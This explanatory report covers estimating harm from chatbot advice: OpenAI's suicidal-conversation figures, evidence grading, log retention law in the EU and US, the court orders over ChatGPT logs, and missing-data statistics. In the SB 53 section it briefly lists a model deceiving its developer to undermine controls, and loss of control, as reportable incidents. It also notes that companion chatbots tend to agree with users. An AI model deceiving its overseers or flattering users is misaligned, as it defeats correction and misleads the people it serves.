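Mengesha and colleagues started with OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figure significantly. The researchers combined this figure with estimates of how many people use ChatGPT, how many of those are in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of traffic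 to AI platforms. They filled in missing months by drawing straight lines between known figures. The table shows the first and last months. The traffic share for December 2025 and both weekly counts follow from the other figures.

| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Share in the United States | 18% | 18% |
| ChatGPT's share of AI platform traffic | 75% | 63% |
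| Weekly US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Share with signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Relevant conversations per week | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Assumed share with a poor response | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations with a poor response per week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

The assumed share of poor responses was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced its default model. The yearly total of relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those with a poor response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful.

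They were not very sure of it. They judged that the totals for poor responses might be off by a factor of 2 and those for relevant conversations by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation then gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" (where both exposure and harm per exposure rise) and 32% to "unclassifiable". The square-root formula helps explain this. The 2025 rate was 0.56 times the 2024 rate, but the combined uncertainty in that ratio is a factor of 3.1, so the range runs from 0.18 to 1.7 and includes a substantial increase.

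Comparing whole years also hides a reversal within 2025. On the paper's assumptions, conversations with a poor response must have risen to roughly 150,000 a week in July, then fallen to about 29,000 a week by December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

### Why the 4 million is so uncertain

The assumed rates of poor responses are the weakest part of the calculation. They came from OpenAI's tests on conversations chosen because they were likely to make the model fail. OpenAI states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. It reported that its October model met its standard in 91% of the self-harm tests and the previous version in 77%, close to the 92% and 80% in the calculation. For older models, Mengesha and colleagues had to work from charts and relative changes,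 and for models before GPT-4o they had no data. Yet about four-fifths of the 2025 total comes from the months when the assumed rate was 60%. If poor responses were a tenth as common in ordinary conversations as in the tests, the total would be 400,000 instead of 4 million.

Some evidence suggests that failures are much rarer in real use than in tests, at least for one product. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. On difficult test prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of Ash's responses were potentially harmful. An AI grader then flagged 800 of 20,000 real conversations for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's separate safety system had missed and found three, or 0.38% of the 800, in which a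 user at risk of self-harm received no crisis resources.

The 0.38% can't replace the 60% because failing to give crisis resources is a narrower fault than failing OpenAI's standard, and because Ash, unlike ChatGPT, was designed for these conversations. Also, only six of the 600 randomly chosen conversations that clinicians read involved suicide or self-harm. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, but that is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 46%.

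The estimate of 12 million relevant conversations could be too low, because OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit indicators. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, which the safety system did not recognise. The estimate of 4 million still seems more likely to be too high than too low, because the test conversations were chosen to produce failures.

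The trend is more believable than the total. If the tests exaggerated every model's failure rate by the same factor, the exaggeration would cancel out in a comparison between years. OpenAI also estimated that poor responses about self-harm in real use had fallen by 65% since its August model, which is close to the 60% reduction implied by the assumed fall from 20% to 8%. The earlier part of the trend is less certain. When clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o on challenging conversations, they found 52% fewer undesired answers, but the assumed fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. An investigator also cannot assume that other kinds of advice improved similarly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reported that, in the donated histories, the share of health conversations with a high-risk answer rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1.

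The calculation also uses one company's figures for every chatbot. ChatGPT's share of use was falling, so any difference between it and its rivals mattered more in 2025 than in 2024. As of May 2026, Google had not published how many Gemini users have such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues add that platforms offering AI characters are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users. Six leading general-purpose models had failure rates between 18% and 52% on the prompts that produced 6.2% for Ash, so one company's failure rate is a poor guide to another's.

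Finally, the 4 million is a count of conversations with poor responses, not people harmed. The calculation assumes each affected user has one relevant conversation a week, so someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot in five weeks is counted five times. If five weeks were typical, the 12 million conversations would involve 2.4 million people. To estimate how many people were harmed, an investigator would also need to know how many were influenced by a poor response, and how many of those came to harm they would otherwise have avoided. Surveys of how often people follow everyday advice can't be used to estimate these numbers.

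Recorded incidents are little help in checking the total. Mengesha and colleagues' software counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025 in one incident database, but almost all came from two general entries. One of these was about OpenAI's own statement on users with suicidal thoughts, so it isn't an independent check on a calculation that starts from OpenAI's figures.

### When to give no estimate

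Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence for both harm and exposure, and they have a rule for when not to estimate at all:

| Grade | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the plausible range exceeds a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree |

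The overall estimate gets the confidence rating of its weaker figure. For self-driving cars, the researchers had official reports of 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, which are grade 1. But they had to piece together the miles driven from industry announcements, which are grade 2, so they rated their confidence as medium. They gave the self-harm estimate the same rating, which seems generous because the failure rates alone could be wrong by a factor of ten.

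They gave no estimate for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Campaigners had documented only a few cases a year, while a handful of federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches in total. The true number could lie almost anywhere between these figures, which differ by a factor of about 10,000.

In the dosing case, whether the rule allows an estimate depends on whether the four errors are independent. If they are, the range is 33 to 690, a factor of 21, and the investigator may publish. If they all go in the same direction, the range is 8 to 2,700, a factor of more than 300, and the investigator should not publish. Even with independent errors, the rule would forbid an estimate if the share harmed were uncertain by a factor of 8 instead of 3.

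The limit of 100 is a convention, and an overconfident analyst can stay within it by choosing narrow ranges. The limit is also the same whatever the estimate is for. A provider deciding whether to warn its users can rely on a range of 8 to 2,700, even though it exceeds the limit, because eight serious falls would justify a warning. A range of 33 to 690 is within the limit but would be nearly useless for deciding how much money to put into a compensation fund.

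### Whether a rough number is better than none

People who lack an estimate tend to treat the recorded cases as the total. In the invented example, that would give a total of 9 people, but the calculated range starts at 33. Working through the steps also shows which figure is most worth measuring. In a survey by Mengesha and colleagues, 42 of 44 people working on AI risk said they would use such estimates if they could trust them.

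The main objection to multiplying the steps is that other people will repeat the result without its assumptions. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reported OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users as 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. The multiplication is correct, but the headline presented an uncertain count of people showing possible signs of suicidal planning as a count of people in distress.

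In 2022 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, published a review concluding that American emergency departments misdiagnose 7.4 million patients a year. *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report* (Sanford, Kaul and McCarthy, 2024) quotes a headline claim that a quarter of a million Americans die each year as a result. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency doctors, traced the 0.2% death rate to a Canadian study of 503 patients, one of whom had died after a misdiagnosis. It added that a true 95% interval would be "absurdly uninformative".

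A standard calculation supports that criticism. One death among 503 patients gives a 95% confidence interval for the death rate of about 0.005% to 1.1%. Applied to the roughly 130 million visits a year that the review's figures imply, that range becomes 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths, with the upper end about 220 times the lower. If the Canadian study were the only evidence, Mengesha and colleagues' rule would not allow an estimate.

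The review's authors replied that it was not. In Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, they cite two independent studies with death rates of 0.2% to 0.3%. They also calculate that their rate would make diagnostic error responsible for 6.7% of deaths associated with emergency rooms, which fits the 5.2% to 13% found in autopsy studies. An estimate like this needs a separate check, and this one makes the 250,000 more plausible than a single death would. But it isn't conclusive, because autopsied patients may not be typical and the evidence from emergency rooms is thin. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that the review extrapolated its overall estimates from four small studies, all outside the United States.

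Sanford and colleagues analysed 553 online comments on the news coverage and found that only 19 evaluated how the researchers had reached their figures, while 111 described bad experiences in emergency rooms. The death estimate spread even though ten professional organisations had protested in a letter that Relias Media dates to 14 December 2022, two days before the headline about a quarter of a million deaths appeared.

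A rough estimate is still worth publishing when the range is narrow enough to help someone make a decision. The range and the weakest assumption should be in the same sentence as the number, where they are harder to leave out. For the dosing error, an investigator might write, "The wrong dose probably injured between 30 and 700 people, and the main uncertainty is how often that dose causes a serious fall."

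## Which chatbot records must be kept, and which are deleted

Multiplying the steps is a last resort for an investigator who has no conversations to read. Whether any conversations survive depends mostly on the provider's retention period, the time it keeps logs before deleting them. As of December 2026, the main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require providers of ordinary chatbots to keep records of what the chatbots told people.

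To support a later estimate of harm, a log would need six things:

| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The question, with any earlier chats or stored facts the chatbot used | To work out the right answer for that person |
| The full answer | To judge whether the advice was wrong |
| The model version and its hidden instructions | To link errors to one release and replay questions |
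| The time | To find the leaflet in force and check that the harm came afterwards |
| A way to reach the user | To warn people, survey them and avoid counting anyone twice |
| The outcome | To find out who was harmed |

The provider has the first four when the chatbot answers, and usually has the fifth if the user is logged in. It rarely learns the outcome. Contact details partly make up for this, because the investigator can ask the user what happened or, with permission, match the account to hospital records.

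Losing one kind of data can make the rest less useful. If a provider kept 12,000 wrong answers without account identifiers, nobody could tell whether they went to 12,000 people or to 10,000, some of whom asked twice.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has detailed logging rules, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after release and overseeing its use. The article lists what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention a chatbot user's question, the answer or contact details. A provider might therefore log the time of a conversation and a safety filter's result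 without keeping the text.

Providers must keep any of these logs they control for at least six months. The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* allows exceptions under other laws, particularly data protection law. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. These could include a clinic, but not a person asking about their own medication at home.

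Keeping records for six months would be long enough to cover the falls in the invented case, which happened within 60 days of the question. It would be too short for a cancer diagnosed two years after a chatbot dismissed the symptoms, or for an error like the one suspected in English breast screening, which officials traced back nine years.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data about those systems after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to analyse the data. The European Commission must publish guidance, including a template for a monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027.

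Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. A provider must report once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. Providers therefore don't have to report harms they never learn about, such as a fall.

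The same article also partly protects the model version. A provider may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This could help an investigator who wants to replay old questions, although the provider may correct the system after informing the authorities.

None of the logging duties has taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

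| Article | Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build high-risk systems that can log events | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 19 and 26(6) | Keep those logs for at least six months | The same |
| 72 and 73 | Monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper, but the high-risk categories apply only from the dates above |
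| 55 | Track and report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Chatbots change so often that few would stay exempt for long, but providers would have a reason to describe each update as minor.

### Why an ordinary chatbot usually falls outside

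A system's classification depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act lists high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants, assessing whether someone can repay a loan and triaging emergency patients. It also classes AI as high-risk in certain regulated products, including some medical devices, that need a safety assessment by an outside body. Telling a member of the public how many tablets to take isn't on the list, but a system sold for triaging emergency patients would be high-risk even if it were built on the same model.

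More chatbots may come to be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of uses without consistently excluding the high-risk ones. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing suggested otherwise. A law firm's analysis, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), concludes that this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and gives ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as examples of multi-purpose systems.

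The guidelines would not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the court agreed with the draft guidelines, the six-month minimum could apply to general chatbots from December 2027. Even then, it would cover only the events that providers had chosen to log.

A chatbot sold as a medical device could become high-risk by the other route from August 2028. But for medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries would come under the EU's separate medical device rules.

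### EU duties that already apply to the largest providers

Article 55 applies to AI models, not to the products built on them. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office was due to begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

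If a leading chatbot recommended a wrong dose that put someone in hospital, and the provider found out, the provider would probably have to report the case, but it would not have to keep the thousands of other conversations in which an investigator might find more victims. Mengesha and colleagues add that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and that no authority has to combine or publish the reports.

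The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office order some chatbot companies to keep all the data needed to assess their compliance with the AI Act. The power covers companies that build a chatbot on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Such an order, which lawyers call a hold, could help an investigator because the company must stop deleting possible evidence. A company that disobeys can be fined.

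A hold has to relate to an obligation under the Act, however, and the provider of an ordinary chatbot has few of these. The provider must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, for example, but a chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose by mistake may not break any rule. The AI Office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply pass the conversations to injured users' lawyers. It also cannot recover anything the company has already deleted.

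### Reporting laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changing or stealing them, that results in death or injury
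- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that undermines the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk

The 150 serious falls in the invented case fit none of these. Their number does not make them a catastrophic risk, because the law limits that term to dangers such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading human control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, defines a critical safety incident the same way. Neither law requires developers to keep ordinary conversations.

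Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. The public will see this count but not the conversations, and the count will leave out any user whose distress the chatbot failed to recognise.

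The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much older rules for medical devices. A manufacturer that learns its device may have caused a death or serious injury must generally report it within 30 days, and must keep a file on the event for at least two years. Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Providers of general chatbots usually say their products are not intended for this, as OpenAI did when it introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026.

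For now, specialised mental health chatbots are in much the same position as general ones. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any of them to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. Many people use general chatbots for medical advice, but that alone does not give the provider the duties of a medical device manufacturer.

Some companies have promised more than the law requires. Wei and Heim mention that companies in Canada have voluntarily committed to keeping information about incidents. This commitment helps only after someone has recognised that an incident took place.

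### What companies keep by choice

Without a general legal duty to keep chatbot records, whether a conversation survives depends on company policy and the user's settings. In late 2025, OpenAI kept an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, then normally removed it from its systems within 30 days. It deleted temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, after about 30 days. Google deleted Gemini conversations after 18 months by default and temporary ones after 72 hours.

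Anthropic's retention policy depended partly on whether users let it train models on their conversations. It could keep the data for up to five years if they did, and otherwise applied a 30-day retention period to conversations they had deleted. Companies often revise these terms, so an investigator needs the policy in force when each conversation took place.

Businesses that build services on a provider's model can sometimes arrange zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store questions or answers after processing them. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot gave the wrong dose under such a contract, the provider would have no conversations to search. The pharmacy might have its own logs, so the investigator should ask both companies.

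Providers also set longer retention periods for conversations that appear to break their rules. Anthropic's policy allowed up to two years. These records are unlikely to help with the dosing error, because asking about a tablet breaks no rule and a filter designed to catch misuse would probably not flag the answer.

The remaining conversations are therefore not a random sample. Users who allow training or never delete anything may differ from other users in health or caution. The next section covers this problem.

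### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court overrode OpenAI's deletion policy in a copyright case. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing the company, alleging that it used their articles without permission. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs. But she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

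By May, the news organisations had suggested in a letter to the court that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. OpenAI still had not told the court whether it would save any without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

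District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining logs would understate the infringement.

OpenAI's strongest objection was that the order affected a huge number of people unconnected to the case. It also argued that the order would be hard to implement and would conflict with European data protection law, according to Gülen (2025), in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*. The order did not apply to business customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI did not store.

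OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside. Its records of consumer conversations from those months are probably unusually complete. They would be valuable for estimating harm from medical advice, but OpenAI holds the deleted chats for the litigation, and outside researchers have no right to see them.

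### The sample of 20 million conversations

The preservation order covered everything that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. In a separate dispute over disclosure, OpenAI had to give 20 million conversations to the news organisations. Gülen confuses the two by describing an order to keep 20 million sampled chats indefinitely.

The Times first asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI then proposed to search this sample and produce only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work. In a court filing of 24 November, OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to the claims, and said the other side conceded this. That would mean fewer than 2,000 of the conversations were related.

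Wang rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she found the conversations relevant and protected by several privacy safeguards, including the removal of identifying details. Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both the privacy objection and the proposal to produce only search results.

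A complete random sample of conversations would be better than search results for estimating harm. A search returns the conversations that appear to contain a problem, which may give a numerator, but the investigator also needs the unrelated conversations for the denominator and to check whether the search missed anything.

Even 20 million conversations may be too few to study a rare error. Wang's order quotes a reference to the "many, many billions" of conversations that OpenAI retains. If there were 20 billion, the sample would contain one in a thousand of them. If each of the 40,000 people in the invented case had one conversation, the sample would include about 40 of them, and about 10 of those who received the wrong dose. Nobody could warn those 10 people, because the sample had no identifying details.

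### Safety records and privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. They must also delete or anonymise the data when they no longer need it. Health data has extra protection, and people can often have their data erased.

There are good reasons for these rules. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and suicidal thoughts that they may have mentioned to nobody else. Hackers can steal stored conversations, and the copyright case shows that opposing lawyers can obtain them in a dispute that has nothing to do with the users. People who expect their conversations to be exposed may leave out embarrassing facts, and could get worse advice as a result.

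Deletion can also hurt users. The doctors treating the man with bromide poisoning could not check what ChatGPT had told him. A provider that has deleted its logs cannot tell which users need a warning, and people who were harmed may be unable to prove what the chatbot advised. The provider might benefit from the missing evidence, so its arguments for deletion deserve some scrutiny even when the privacy concerns are real.

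The GDPR allows companies to keep data for some purposes, such as complying with a legal obligation or defending a legal claim. A company would find it much harder to justify keeping every identifiable conversation for years in case someone later wanted to count injuries. The AI Act does not remove this difficulty, because it generally leaves data protection law unchanged.

The Digital Omnibus contains an exception that lets companies use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems if other data, such as anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must restrict access, use safeguards such as replacing names with codes, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The exception does not cover counting people harmed by wrong advice, but lawmakers could use it as a model for one that does.

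### Ways to keep less and still learn something

A provider could keep totals and delete the conversations. Each month, it might record how many accounts asked about each medicine and which model version answered. In the invented case, this could preserve the figure of 40,000 if the provider counted each account only once before deleting the account identifiers. If each person asked on an average of 1.5 days, adding up daily totals would give 60,000. The provider would also have to choose the right subjects to count from the start, and nobody could check the answers later from the totals.

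If the provider kept a random 1% of conversations, without names, it would have about 400 of the 40,000, assuming one conversation per person. About 100 of them would contain the wrong dose. The provider could then estimate that 25% of people were told the wrong dose, plus or minus about 4 percentage points, which is roughly 8,300 to 11,700 people. This is accurate enough for many decisions, and the provider could delete the other 99% of conversations.

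To warn people as well, the provider would need to keep identifiers for a limited time. It could replace each name with a code, separately store the list that links codes to accounts, and destroy that list after perhaps a year. Until then, it could find the people who received a particular wrong answer. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, because a conversation may still identify someone by mentioning a rare disease, a street and an employer. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging raises privacy concerns even when organisations use codes or totals, and cite research on attacks that re-identify people.

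A hold triggered by the discovery of a fault is more targeted. Once the provider had good reason to suspect the dosing error, it would stop deleting conversations that mentioned the medicine and continue deleting the rest. The hold would affect 40,000 people, far fewer than the order in the copyright case did.

The main weakness of such a hold is that it may come too late. Suppose the wrong answers were spread evenly over the 60 days and the provider deleted each conversation after a fixed number of days. If *R* is the retention period and *D* is the day on which the hold begins, counted from the start of the error, then for holds from day 60 onwards

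share of wrong answers that survive = (60 + *R* − *D*)/60,

with negative results counting as zero and results above 1 counting as 1.

| Hold begins on | Wrong answers left with 30-day retention | Wrong answers left with 180-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Day 75 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Day 90 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Day 210 | 0 | 5,000 |

Longer retention gives people extra time they may need to notice the fault. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A plausible but wrong dose is probably harder for software to detect than most faults in a cloud service. The provider might not hear about it until a doctor links an injury to the chatbot. The man with bromide poisoning had been taking bromide for three months when he reached hospital, so a 30-day retention period would have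 ended before any doctor saw him.

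## Estimating from the logs that survive

In April 2016 the British software company TPP found a fault in the QRISK2 calculator it had built into SystmOne, a medical records system. QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and family doctors used it when deciding who needed treatment to prevent heart disease. It is a fixed formula, much simpler than a chatbot, but its scores are also advice. The scores it gave in SystmOne could have been wrong since 2009.

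Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP had left out some clinical codes and mistranslated others between coding systems. The fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The first lists practices received went back only to October 2015, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Anyone who treated those lists as complete would have missed about six of the seven affected years.

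TPP could recalculate the scores because the facts behind them, such as age and cholesterol, were still in patients' medical records. Pulse's *In full* reprints a letter in which NHS England told practices that the average gap between old and new scores was relatively small. A small error changes the recommended treatment only when a score is close to a threshold. In 2016 the guidelines recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to many people with a risk above 10%. A patient scored at 13% instead of 14% would have received the same advice, but one scored at 9.5% instead of 10.5% might have gone without the drug. TPP said only a "handful" of patients had crossed a threshold because of the error, which would still be thousands of people if TPP meant a handful in each practice.

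The recalculation used patients' current records, so it did not show exactly what each score should have been at the time. A score might have risen because of the fault or because the patient was several years older. Statins had lowered the cholesterol of patients already taking them, so their doctors couldn't know what their scores would have been without the drug.

Doctors also had to judge whether, with the right score, they "would have made a different decision at the time", as Grant Ingrams, a doctors' representative, told Pulse. The threshold for statins had been 20% until 2014, so an error in 2012 that moved a score between 12% and 15% probably made no difference. Many doctors didn't rely on the calculator. *Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention*, a study of 227 practices, found that only 30.5% of new statin prescriptions followed a recorded QRISK2 score.

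NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed. Each participating practice had to declare how many records it had reviewed and how many patients needed a consultation to update their treatment. The total number of patients needing a consultation would be a better guide than the 260,000 to how many people's care the fault might have changed. But practices could choose whether to take part, and Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* found that about half had not opened their lists. The lists also covered patients registered with a practice in 2016, so they would presumably have left out a man whose risk the calculator understated in 2010 and who died of a heart attack in 2014.

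### Three ways records go missing

A patient who died because of a wrong score is much harder to find than one who came to no harm. Whether missing records matter depends on this kind of link between harm and the chance of finding the patient, and statisticians distinguish three situations.

Records are missing completely at random if only chance determines which ones are lost. If a disk failure destroyed a random tenth of a provider's logs, the share of wrong answers in the remaining logs would, on average, equal the share in the full set.

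The second kind is misleadingly called "missing at random". Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that the missing records may differ systematically from the surviving ones, as long as known characteristics fully explain the differences. Suppose a chatbot's website users delete more of their chats than its app users, and also get more wrong answers. The surviving logs would contain too few wrong answers overall, but those from each platform would still be typical of that platform. The statin study found a similar pattern. Patients without a recorded QRISK2 score had a higher risk on average, largely because they were older, and an analyst who knows their ages can adjust for that.

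Records are missing not at random if their loss depends on what the investigator wants to measure, even after allowing for known characteristics. Someone who ended a relationship on a chatbot's advice might delete the conversation because rereading it is painful. Harm can also make records more likely to survive, since a person who is thinking of suing will probably keep every message.

An investigator can't tell for certain from the surviving data which kind of missing data they have, because the evidence is in the missing records. *The current practice of handling and reporting missing outcome data* therefore describes repeating an analysis under different assumptions as essential.

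### Weighting the survivors

In the invented case, suppose the provider keeps conversations for 30 days and stops deleting them on day 60, when it discovers the fault. The conversations of the 20,000 people who asked in the first 30 days are gone. Of the 20,000 who asked later, 20% deleted their chats. That leaves 16,000 conversations, 4,000 of which contain the wrong dose.

If the provider still knows that 40,000 people asked, the investigator can give each surviving conversation a weight, which is the number of people it has to represent:

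weight = people who asked / conversations left = 40,000 / 16,000 = 2.5.

Multiplying 4,000 by 2.5 gives 10,000, the true number. The method works here because 25% of the missing answers were wrong too.

When groups differ both in how often they delete chats and in how often they get wrong answers, each group needs its own weight. The next table changes the invented case so that website users do both more often than app users:

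| | App | Website | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who asked | 24,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Conversations left | 10,800 | 5,200 | 16,000 |
| Wrong answers among those left | 1,620 | 2,080 | 3,700 |
| Weight | 2.22 | 3.08 | |
| Estimated wrong answers | 3,600 | 6,400 | 10,000 |

A single weight of 2.5 would have given an estimate of 9,250. To use separate weights, the investigator must know how many people asked through the app and how many through the website, including those whose conversations have been deleted, so the provider has to save these totals before it deletes anything.

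Weighting can work well for one count and badly for another. In the case with 4,000 surviving wrong answers, suppose 75 of the 150 people harmed asked in the last 30 days. If 60% of those 75 deleted their chats in distress, while the total number of deletions stayed the same, 30 would remain in the logs. The estimate of wrong answers would hardly change, at about 9,900. But an investigator who surveyed the remaining users, found the 30 and multiplied by 2.5 would report 75 people harmed, half the true number. If all 75 had instead kept their chats as evidence, the estimate would be about 190.

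The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that analysts who record more background characteristics should be more confident that they have captured the differences between people who answer a survey and people who don't. Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that nothing guarantees this, and that data can be missing at random given a few characteristics but not given a longer list. Their objection seems particularly strong for harm from chatbots. A provider may know each user's country, device and subscription, but it can't tell from these whether the user fell and then deleted the chat.

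### The range without assumptions

An investigator who doesn't trust the weights can use the surviving records alone to find the lowest and highest possible number of wrong answers. The total is 4,000, the number in the logs, if every missing answer was right, and 28,000 if all 24,000 missing answers were wrong.

If *s* is the share of conversations that survive and *e* is the share of those that are wrong, the overall share of wrong answers lies between

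*s* × *e* and *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*).

With *s* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.25, the range is 10% to 70%. Its width is always 1 − *s*, the share of records that are missing. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't narrow it, so a chatbot with ten times as many users and the same share of missing logs would have a range just as wide.

These limits can be very wide. Dominitz and Manski apply them to a US election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case limits for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative.

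Their main use is as a starting point. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. For the dosing error, this might look as follows:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 to 28,000 |
| The chatbot was wrong equally often in the first and last 30 days | 8,000 to 16,000 |
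| The share of wrong answers in chats that users deleted was within 10 percentage points of the share in chats they kept | 9,200 to 10,800 |
| The two shares were the same | 10,000 |

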